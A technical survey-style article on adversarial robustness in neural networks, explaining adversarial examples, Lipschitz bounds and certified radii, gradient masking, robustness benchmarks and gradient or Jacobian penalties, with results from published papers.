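# Lipschitz and Consistency Regularisation Against Unstable Predictions

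## What makes a prediction unstable, and how is stability measured?

Lipschitz regularisation and consistency regularisation are two families of methods for training neural networks whose outputs stay stable when the input changes slightly. Ordinary training does not ensure this. An attacker can make an image classifier name the wrong object by adding a carefully computed pattern to a photograph, too faint for a person to notice. Snow, blur or heavy compression can have the same effect without an attacker. Lipschitz methods limit how much the network's output can change for a given change in its input. Consistency methods run the network on several versions of the same input during training and penalise differences between the outputs. Researchers have tested both mostly on image classifiers, and more recently on language models.

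A classifier takes an input, such as the 3,072 numbers in a 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph, and computes a score, or logit, for each class. The prediction is the class with the largest score, and the margin is that score minus the runner-up's. With scores of 2.1 for cat, 1.8 for dog and −0.5 for lorry, the prediction is cat and the margin is 0.3. In training, where the true class is known, the margin is the true class's score minus the best other score, so a wrong prediction has a negative margin. A prediction flips when a change in the input raises another class's score above that of the predicted class. Stability therefore depends on how large the margin is and how fast the scores change with the input.

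### How small changes add up

Even in a very simple model, small input changes can shift a score by a surprisingly large amount. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can change each input by at most 0.01. Raising an input with a positive weight, or lowering one with a negative weight, adds up to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score. Doing this for all 1,000 inputs adds 0.1, enough to overtake another class that was ahead by 0.08. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, with n inputs, an average weight size of m and a largest allowed change of ε per input, the score can shift by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

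If a coin toss instead decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.01, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.003, about thirty times less than under the deliberate change.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

The systematic study of such changes began in computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used the gradient of a classifier's output to move an input across the decision boundary. On handwritten digits, a limited change in grey levels made a linear classifier classify a "3" as a "7", although the image hardly resembled a "7". They also attacked a more practical target, a detector that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing content tends to break such a file, so they only added content. Adding five to ten keywords almost always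 got a malicious file past a linear detector.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and coined the term "adversarial example" for the altered input. They searched for the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel in its valid range, and found one for every image they tried. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they tested a small network with 1.64% test error. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on its training images to zero. Random noise five times as strong, at 0.3 per pixel, caused errors on only 5% of them.

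The altered images also caused errors in other networks. A network trained on a separate half of the data had an error rate of 5.9% on them, compared with 2.4% on images with random noise of the same strength. When the changes were scaled up to 0.1 per pixel, the error rates were 43% and 2.7%. An accident of one training run could not explain these results, which also meant that an attacker might not need access to the network under attack.

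### The size of a change and the sensitivity to it

A norm measures the size of a change by turning a list of changes into a single number. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest entry in absolute value. A change of 0.3 in one pixel and −0.4 in another has an l2 norm of 0.5 and an l-infinity norm of 0.4. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed in the stated norm. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity (eight brightness levels out of 255 for every pixel value) and 0.5 in l2. These budgets allow quite different changes. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255, which the l-infinity budget allows, gives an l2 norm of about 1.74, well above the l2 budget of 0.5. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and budget.

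The Lipschitz constant measures a function's sensitivity as the smallest number L such that outputs never differ by more than L times the difference in inputs. For the weighted sum above, the constant in the l2 norm is the length of the weight vector, about 0.316. Moving every input by 0.01 is also a change of l2 length 0.316, and the product of the two is 0.1, which equals the shift the attacker achieved. In the l-infinity norm the constant is 10, and 10 × 0.01 is again 0.1. A global constant holds over all inputs and a local one only near a given input. For inputs between 0 and 1, the function x² has a global constant of 2, but its local constant close to 0.1 is only about 0.2.

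Szegedy and colleagues had already analysed deep networks in this way. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For AlexNet, an image classifier with eight such layers, they computed upper bounds between 2.75 and 11 per layer. Multiplied together, these come to roughly 790,000, before counting the normalisation layers. The real amplification may be far below this ceiling, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues noted that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, but small enough ones rule them out. They suggested adding the bounds to the training loss as a penalty.

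Derivatives describe sensitivity at a single point. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. The input gradient is the derivative of this loss with respect to the input. If its entry for a pixel is 0.5, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. The Jacobian collects the derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. For inputs a and b, the scores 2a − b and a + 3b give a Jacobian with rows (2, −1) and (1, 3).

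A function called softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities that add up to one. The KL divergence measures how far one such distribution, p, is from another, q. It is the sum over classes of p × log(p/q), and it is zero when the two are equal. Suppose a network predicts (0.9, 0.1) on a clean image. If it predicts (0.8, 0.2) on an altered copy, the divergence is 0.04, and if it predicts (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.23. Swapping p and q in the second case gives 0.31, because the divergence depends on their order.

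### Worst cases, random noise and common corruptions

An attacker looks for the most damaging change within the budget. Random noise isn't chosen to cause errors, which is why the MNIST network above could withstand strong noise and still fail completely under a much weaker attack. Common corruptions, such as blur, fog and compression, can alter an image far more than an attacker's budget would allow, but they aren't tailored to the classifier either. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguished worst-case performance under attack from average-case performance under corruption. They built ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five severities to the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. According to Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AUGMIX*, the error of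 modern classifiers rises from 22% on the ordinary images to 64% on the corrupted ones.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark measures each network's errors relative to AlexNet's. The corruption error for fog, for example, is a network's error rate summed over the five severities of fog, divided by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruption types. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7%. Its error on clean images was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 55%, so its relative improvement over AlexNet was considerably larger on clean images than on corrupted ones.

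A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, uses short sequences in which an image slowly tilts, brightens or shifts. The flip probability is the share of pairs of neighbouring frames on which the prediction changes (for noise, each pair is a noisy frame and the clean one). Dividing it by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate. Neither measure uses the correct label, so a network that gives every image the same label would have a flip rate of zero. The flip rate is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

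### Attacks and adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method, the attack that needs the least computation. It computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, it made one type of deep network misclassify 89.4% of images. The attack treats the network as linear, so its success favours the simpler explanation that, at least close to the input, many small changes add up. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" of input space that test sets almost never sample.

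A single straight step is less reliable farther from the input, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. It starts from a point within the budget, often chosen at random. It then repeatedly computes the input gradient, takes a short step that raises the loss, and moves the result back to the nearest allowed point if it has left the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

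Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem, in which θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the input x, and y for the true class:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

At each training step, PGD attacks the current batch of images, and the weights are then adjusted to the attacked versions. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the resulting network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. Training against the one-step attack gave no robustness to PGD at larger budgets. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted one class for every image. PGD training also gives no guarantee of robustness, because PGD only approximates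 the inner maximum. Training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

Researchers who test their own defence with PGD must choose its step size and loss, and a poor choice makes the defence look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) removes those choices with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, one of them with a loss built from ratios of score differences; the third looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction; and the fourth is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. On 49 published models without random components, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than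 in the original papers for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence, it fell by three points, to 44.0%.

AutoAttack is still the standard robustness test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a best CIFAR-10 result of 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the 8/255 budget, with 93.6% on clean images. But stronger attacks exist. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites one that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

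### Gradient masking

Many of the collapsed results are due to gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attack while harmful changes remain within the budget. Large scores alone can cause it. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 leaves every prediction the same but turns a margin of 3 into 300. Softmax then gives the top class a probability so close to one that the computer rounds the rest to zero. The gradient of the usual loss vanishes, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with this fault, whose accuracy was 79.67% under the version of PGD that uses the usual loss and 40.22% under all four attacks. In an early instance from the PDF study, neural networks first looked much harder to evade than other detectors because their output was nearly flat far from the decision boundary. Adding a search term that drew the attack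 towards legitimate files removed much of that advantage.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly. They also listed warning signs:

- a one-step attack beats a many-step attack;
- an attack without access to the network's internals beats one with full access;
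- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Any of these symptoms is good reason to distrust a result. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that their absence proves less, because some masked defences show none of them.

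### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers estimate it from above and below. An attack gives an upper estimate because all robust inputs are counted as robust, along with any fragile inputs for which the search failed to find a change that causes an error.

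Certified robust accuracy comes from below. It counts the inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that the prediction cannot change within a stated distance, the certified radius. The proof may rest on the margin and a Lipschitz constant, or on randomised smoothing, a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. Every input with a valid proof is truly robust, but a loose proof misses some inputs that are robust as well. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, write the result as a chain:

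certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The verified lower bound on robust accuracy can be close to the upper bound found by attacks. For one MNIST network with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein give a verified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 93.96%, a gap of less than one percentage point. Without a certificate, there is no lower bound, and a reported robust accuracy can only fall as attacks improve.

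### Two ways to train for stability

One way to limit sensitivity directly is to add the size of the input gradient or the Jacobian to the training loss, which flattens the function around the training examples. Another is to constrain the weights of each layer, which puts a known upper bound on the Lipschitz constant for all inputs and makes it possible to prove limits on how much predictions can change.

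The alternative is a consistency loss, which penalises disagreement between a model's outputs or internal features on two or more versions of an input. AugMix, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, makes two randomly altered copies of each training image and averages the predicted distributions for the original and both copies. It then adds the mean KL divergence of the three distributions from that average to the ordinary loss. The added term does not use the true label, so the ordinary loss must keep the predictions correct. The term also applies only to the versions supplied in training, so the choice of attacked images, noisy copies or reworded prompts largely determines which changes the model learns to ignore.

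## What does a Lipschitz bound guarantee?

If a classifier's scores change slowly as its input changes, a small perturbation cannot erase a large margin. Given the Lipschitz constant L of the scores, a few lines of algebra convert the margin into a certified radius within which no attack can change the prediction.

### From margin to radius

Suppose an attacker adds a change δ to the input, and write ‖δ‖ for its l2 length. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the guarantee in three steps:

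1. By the definition of L, the list of scores as a whole moves by an l2 distance of at most L × ‖δ‖.
2. To shrink the margin, the top score has to fall by some amount a, or a rival score has to rise by some amount b. Moving any other score would only use up part of the allowance, so a² + b² can be as large as (L × ‖δ‖)² but no larger.
3. Under that limit, a + b is largest when the two are equal, and it then comes to √2 × L × ‖δ‖.

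The margin therefore falls by at most √2 × L for each unit of distance, and the prediction cannot change as long as

‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 × L).

If the top score is 3.0 and the runner-up is 1.6, the margin is 1.4. The smallest change that ties them moves each score by 0.7, to 2.3, and has length √(0.7² + 0.7²) = 0.99. With L = 1, the input must move at least as far as the scores do, so the certified radius is about 0.99, nearly twice the usual l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Raising L to 100 reduces the radius to 0.0099, which is less than a change of three brightness levels in a single pixel value.

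The factor √2 applies to the l2 norm. Brau and colleagues give the general version, in which the factor for l-infinity is 2 because both scores can change by the full L × ‖δ‖ at once. With L = 1 in that norm, the same two scores would give a radius of 0.7.

### Margin, scale and correctness

A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless L is small. Brau and colleagues measured how the margins of two networks changed with distance from a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 started with a margin of 10.2 and lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A drop that steep requires a Lipschitz constant of at least about 100. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

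Rescaling the scores doesn't help either, because it multiplies the margin and L by the same factor and leaves the radius where it was.

The certificate also guarantees only stability, not correctness. If a network labels an image of a cat as a lorry with a certified radius of 0.99, it gives the same wrong label to every image within that distance. Certified robust accuracy therefore does not count such images as successes.

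### Multiplying the layers

For a deep network, the simplest way to bound L is to go layer by layer, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet. If the first layer stretches distances by at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁ × L₂. The constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and adding a fixed bias has no effect on it. ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. For a plain network with weight matrices W₁ to W_K and ReLUs between them, this gives

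L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖.

Many modern networks also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. As Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, such a block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 plus that of the part the connection skips. If the skipped parts each have a constant of 0.5, twenty blocks in sequence give a bound of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

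The product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid upper bound, but it can be far too high. For example, if the first layer's matrix is diag(2, 0.5) and the second's is diag(0.5, 2), the two layers together return the input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. But each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4. With ten such pairs in a row, the true constant would still be 1, but the bound would exceed a million.

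*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) measured this gap on trained networks with only two inputs, for which a fine grid search comes close to the true constant. With four layers, the product bound was 33 and the grid search found 6.6. With ten layers, the figures were 19,248 and 17. The paper's own method, SeqLip, takes two neighbouring layers at a time and looks for the on/off pattern of the ReLUs between them that allows the most stretching. It lowered the ten-layer bound to 2,463 and the bound for AlexNet from 36 million to about 5.5 million. With that AlexNet bound, even a margin of 10 would give a radius of about a millionth, far smaller than a change of one brightness level in one pixel value.

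### Global and local constants

A global Lipschitz constant must cover the function's steepest slope anywhere in input space. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) pointed out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that this makes it poorly suited to classifiers. An ideal robust classifier would be almost flat within each class and change sharply between classes. Those sharp changes would determine the global constant, which would then apply even to inputs far from them.

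Their guarantee uses only the slopes near the input x. Let c be the predicted class and j a rival, and let G_j(R) be the largest gradient norm of the score difference F_c − F_j within a distance R of x. On a straight path from x, the difference can fall by at most G_j(R) per unit of distance, as long as the path stays within R. The prediction is therefore safe up to the distance

min { R, the smallest over rivals j of (F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / G_j(R) },

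and one may choose whichever R makes this largest. For l2 changes, the gradient norm is also the l2 norm. For l-infinity changes, it is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries.

Suppose there is one rival, the margin is 1.4, and the steepest slope of the score difference is 2 within a distance of 0.3, 2.5 within 0.5 and 4 within 0.6. For the first ball, 1.4 / 2 = 0.7, but the guaranteed radius is only 0.3 because the slope bound applies only inside the ball. For the second, 1.4 / 2.5 = 0.56, so the radius is likewise limited to 0.5. The third gives 1.4 / 4 = 0.35. The best guarantee is therefore 0.5. If the slope reached 100 somewhere far away, using a global constant would reduce the radius to 1.4 / 100 = 0.014.

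There is no √2 here because the theorem works with score differences directly. If two scores rise and fall together, their difference hardly changes, so the certified radius is larger. For a linear classifier the guarantee is exact, because some change of exactly that length produces a tie. The original proof needed smooth activation functions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extended it to ReLU networks, whose gradients jump when a neuron switches on or off.

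Hein and Andriushchenko compared local and global guarantees on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The local radius was larger in every case. The average ratio of global to local radius ranged from 0.69 for an unregularised MNIST network to 0.13 for a CIFAR-10 network trained with dropout (which randomly switches off neurons during training). They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. But their global constant was a product of layer norms, so the gap reflects looseness from both the product bound and the use of a single constant for all inputs.

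Tsuzuku and colleagues separated the effect of the layer-by-layer bound from that of using a global constant, on a small convolutional network for digits. Replacing the computed bound with an estimate of the true global constant made the radius about 40 times larger. Switching from the global to the local constant added only another 13%. The smallest successful attack they found was 1.8 times as far away as the local radius. These factors are estimates, because both constants came from the largest gradients a search found, but they suggest that the layer-by-layer bound caused most of the shortfall in the radius.

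Training can remove much of that loss. When Tsuzuku and colleagues trained the network to keep its margins large relative to the computed bound, the three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. That radius is slightly larger than the median change of 0.97 that the attack needed on the ordinary network.

Some networks have no global Lipschitz constant. The self-attention layers of language models multiply the input by weights computed from that same input, so their sensitivity grows without limit as the inputs get larger. Luo and colleagues list several bounds that hold within a ball around a given input, but these grow with both the length of the text and the size of the input.

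A classifier can also be designed so that the certified distance equals the true distance to the decision boundary. With two classes, the score difference can serve as a single score that is zero on the boundary. If this score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, its absolute value is never more than the distance to the boundary. At distance t from a flat boundary, a score of 0.5t is valid but certifies only half the distance, while a score of t certifies all of it. Brau and colleagues describe signed-distance classifiers, which aim to certify the full distance by keeping the length of the score's gradient at exactly 1. The sign of the score then gives the class, and its absolute value is the length of the smallest adversarial change.

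### Computing the constant

Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding L exactly is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two layers, so no method can do it efficiently for every network unless P = NP. If we fix which ReLUs are on, the network is linear and its constant is easy to compute. But 20 hidden neurons allow about a million on/off patterns, and 100 allow about 10³⁰.

Power iteration estimates the largest stretch of each layer's weight matrix, one layer at a time. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. For diag(2, 0.5), whose largest stretch is 2, a vector that starts halfway between the axes is stretched 1.46 times at first and 1.996 times after one round. Convergence is slower when the second-largest stretch is close to the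 largest. During training, one round per update is enough because the weights change so little between updates. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as adding one image to each batch.

The estimate approaches the true norm from below. Because the certificate divides by L, using 1.46 instead of 2 would make the radius 37% too large and the certificate false. Tsuzuku and colleagues added a correction for the remaining error. With one random start, the corrected estimate has up to an 80% chance of falling below the true norm, but taking the largest result from 128 starts reduces that chance to less than one in a trillion. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which works on the whole matrix instead of one vector and approaches the norm from above.

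Other methods treat the network as a whole. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab and colleagues (2019) used the fact that a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, nor in the opposite direction. Their method, LipSDP, writes this as a quadratic constraint for each neuron. It then finds the smallest number t for which the constraints guarantee that the squared change in the network's output is at most t times the squared change in its input. The square root of t is an upper bound on L. Finding t is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle at moderate sizes. On MNIST networks, the bounds nearly equalled the true constant.

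Luo and colleagues describe two further approaches for ReLU networks. Fast-Lip identifies which neurons are always on or always off within a given ball, and uses the worst case for the rest. LipMIP represents each neuron's state as a zero or a one and solves the resulting integer program exactly.

Sampling is simpler but gives no guarantee. CLEVER, the method of Weng and colleagues, computes gradients at random points around an input, keeps the largest norms and fits a statistical distribution to them to estimate the true maximum. The samples can all miss a steep region that takes up a tiny part of the ball. Even with two inputs, a search method called simulated annealing found a slope of only 5.8 in Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, where the grid search had found 17.

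| Method | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | Norm of one layer, approached from below | A few matrix multiplications |
| Product of layer norms | Global upper bound if the norms are not underestimates; often very loose | Little more than the norms themselves |
| SeqLip | Tighter global upper bound; the fast version is approximate | A search over on/off patterns for each pair of layers |
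| LipSDP | Global upper bound, close to exact on small networks | A solver whose matrix has a row for every input and hidden neuron |
| Fast-Lip | Local upper bound | A separate calculation for every input |
| LipMIP | Exact constant in the l1 and l-infinity norms | Exponential time in the worst case |
| CLEVER, annealing, grid search | Estimate or lower bound; can miss the steepest point | Many gradient computations; grids work only with a handful of inputs |

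Only an upper bound or the exact value can support a certificate. Lower estimates are still useful for checking how loose an upper bound is.

### The objection from ReLU networks

A loose bound also restricts what a network can learn when the network is trained to keep that bound small. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) argued in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that this restriction limited the certificates of the time.

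Huster and colleagues first showed that the data allow much larger certificates. Suppose that any two images from different classes are more than a distance c apart. Define a score that is 1 or −1 at each image, depending on its class, and shrinks steadily to zero at a distance of c/2. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 2/c and correctly classifies every point within c/2 of an image. In l2, 95% of MNIST images are at least 4.06 from the nearest image of another class, and 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 away. Certified radii of about 2.0 and 2.3 are therefore possible for those images. As Huster and colleagues acknowledged, a function built this way would probably do badly on new images, so it shows only that a function with a small Lipschitz constant can fit the data.

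Trained networks fell well short of this. Huster and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalised the product of its layer norms. A stronger penalty at first enlarged the certified region, but it lowered accuracy on clean images and eventually stopped helping. The same happened on the training images, so the networks were underfitting rather than memorising. Adding layers helped only slightly in l2, and in l-infinity the deeper networks were hard to train.

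Huster and colleagues explain this with the absolute value function, |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the l-infinity norm, the first layer has a constant of 1 and the second a constant of 2, so the product bound is 2. They proved that no ReLU network can compute |x| with a lower product bound. Their proof adds up the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the sizes of the slopes at the two far ends, and shows that the total cannot exceed twice the product bound. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and the ends contribute 1 each, so the total is 4 and the bound must be at least 2. A zigzag with ten turns and slopes of 1 and −1 has a total of 22, so its product bound must be at least 11, although its true constant is still 1. A penalty on the product therefore discourages functions that bend often, even if they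 are never steep.

The proof applies to l-infinity. Huster and colleagues extended it to l2 by assuming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its l-infinity norm, which isn't true in general. For example, the column (1, −1) has a spectral norm of 1.41 and an l-infinity norm of 1. However, Brau and colleagues cite later work that still supports the concern by showing that ReLU networks with constrained layer norms cannot represent the absolute value without shrinking gradients.

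A tighter bound gave some support to the explanation. An existing method bounds two layers jointly by taking the largest slope over all on/off patterns of the neurons between them. For |x| it gives the correct value of 1. When Huster and colleagues penalised this bound instead, the MNIST certificates improved, and the trained network computed a function that no network with the same product bound could represent. But the joint bound can still be too loose, because it includes patterns that never occur. The function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) has a slope of 0 or 1 everywhere, and its two neurons are never on together. The method returns 2 because it includes the case where both are on.

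Huster and colleagues concluded that the field needed networks that could represent any function with a given Lipschitz constant and whose computed bound would equal that constant. Later work pursued this goal with new activation functions such as GroupSort.

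## How well do penalties on input gradients work?

Gradient penalties add the size of the slope at each training image to the loss, which avoids relying on loose layer-by-layer bounds. They don't certify robustness, because they leave the slope everywhere else unchecked, so robustness has to be measured by attacking the model. For years, the results on large images were poor or disputed. The best recent result comes within five points of adversarial training on ImageNet, but it depends on smooth activation functions.

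### What the gradient predicts

For a small change δ, the first-order expansion of the loss is

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + δ · g,

where g is the input gradient and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. To first order, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is the worst change within an l-infinity budget. It raises the loss by about ε times the l1 norm of g, which is the sum of its absolute entries. Under an l2 budget, the worst change points along g and the rise is ε times its l2 norm.

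A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every entry of the loss gradient is 0.001, its l1 norm is 150.5, and an attack that changes each value by up to 4/255 can raise the loss by about 2.4. This would cut the probability of the true class from 0.90 to about 0.085. The l2 norm of the same gradient is only 0.39, so an attack with an l2 budget of 0.5 would raise the loss by about 0.19. A penalty should therefore use the gradient norm that matches the attack.

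Robust networks have small gradients. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured the average l1 norm of the input gradient on 10,000 ImageNet images. For Swin-B, an image transformer, the norm was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. In the adversarially trained network, it averaged 11 on images where the prediction withstood a PGD attack and 76 on images where it did not. This is only a correlation, and small gradients could be a by-product of robustness.

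### Training by double backpropagation

To penalise the gradient, training has to differentiate a derivative. A first backward pass through the network computes g. The training objective then becomes

loss(x) + λ × ‖g‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A second backward pass, which runs through the first one as well, computes how this total changes with each weight. Drucker and Le Cun introduced the technique in 1992 as double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new data.

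Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested the penalty as a defence in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained small convolutional networks on three sets of digits and letters and attacked them with the one-step method. The penalised networks held up well against images crafted to fool other networks. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to a budget of 0.3, the budget used in its training, and the penalty was generally better beyond that. But the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to attacks computed on their own gradients, and the resulting images fooled all the other networks too. For iterated attacks, Ross and Doshi-Velez replaced accuracy with a small study of 11 people, because the altered digits often looked like the attacker's target class. The experiments therefore suggested some protection against attacks crafted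 on other networks, but left open how the penalised networks would fare against PGD.

As in the earlier case of gradient masking by large scores, the loss gradient can be small simply because the network is confident. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.999, which corresponds to a margin of 6.9, and the margin falls by 100 for each unit of distance in the worst direction. The loss gradient then has a length of only 0.1, yet the prediction flips at a distance of 0.069. The first-order expansion predicts that the loss will rise by 0.007 over that distance, but it rises by 0.69, a hundred times as much.

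### Penalising the Jacobian

In *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, Wu and Li (2024) give this as a reason to penalise the Jacobian of the scores, which stays large in such a case. The usual measure of its size is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of its squared entries. For a Jacobian with rows (2, −1) and (1, 3), this is 4 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 15.

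Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, replaced these with a random projection:

1. Draw a random direction v of length 1, with one entry per class.
2. Multiply each score by its entry in v and add up the products, which gives a single number.
3. Compute the gradient of that number with respect to the input, in one backward pass.
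4. Square the gradient's length and multiply by the number of classes.

The result equals the squared Frobenius norm on average. In the example, v = (1, 0) gives 2 × 5 = 10, v = (0, 1) gives 2 × 10 = 20, and v = (0.6, 0.8) gives about 14.5. The errors partly cancel across a batch, and with 100 images per batch, training with one projection produced networks almost identical to those from the exact method. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small MNIST network and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had reported that using a random projection did not reduce accuracy, and that penalising the scores worked somewhat better than penalising the probabilities.

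On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average Frobenius norm from 32.9 to 1.1 while clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the size of the weights, reduced the norm only to 4.6. Hoffman and colleagues also reported significant gains against noise and attacks, but this was a year before AutoAttack existed. A later variant penalises the length of the longest row of the Jacobian, which targets the most sensitive score. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) reports that this improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two harder sets of small photographs. Its robustness tests used the one-step attack and PGD, both of which gradient masking can defeat.

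Wu and Li connected the Jacobian penalty to adversarial training. They first replaced the worst-case loss within the budget with its first-order expansion. They then used the fact that the usual loss cannot change faster than the scores by more than a fixed factor, which is at most √2 if the l2 norm measures the change in the scores and at most 1 if the l1 norm does. For an l-infinity budget this gives

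worst-case loss ≲ loss(x) + ε × (sum of the absolute entries of the Jacobian),

and for an l2 budget

worst-case loss ≲ loss(x) + ε/2 + ε × (squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian).

The sign ≲ marks an approximate bound, valid only to the extent that the loss is close to linear across the whole budget. The l2 version is also loose. For the Jacobian above and ε = 0.1, it allows the loss to rise by 1.55, although the step before squaring limits the rise to 0.55. Because the full penalty may be too strong, Wu and Li multiplied it by an adjustable weight, but with a weight below 1 the expression need not be a bound. They also proved a limit on how much worse the penalised loss can be on new data than on the training data. This result is about the penalised loss, so it also depends on the linear approximation. Their experiments used MNIST and supported using the penalised loss in place of the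 robust loss.

### When the loss bends

The linear approximation is poor for ordinary networks. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255. After ordinary training, its accuracy was 38.0% under the one-step attack and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. If the loss had been linear within the budget, one step would have reduced accuracy as much as 20. After extra training on attacked images, the two figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, so the loss had become much closer to linear.

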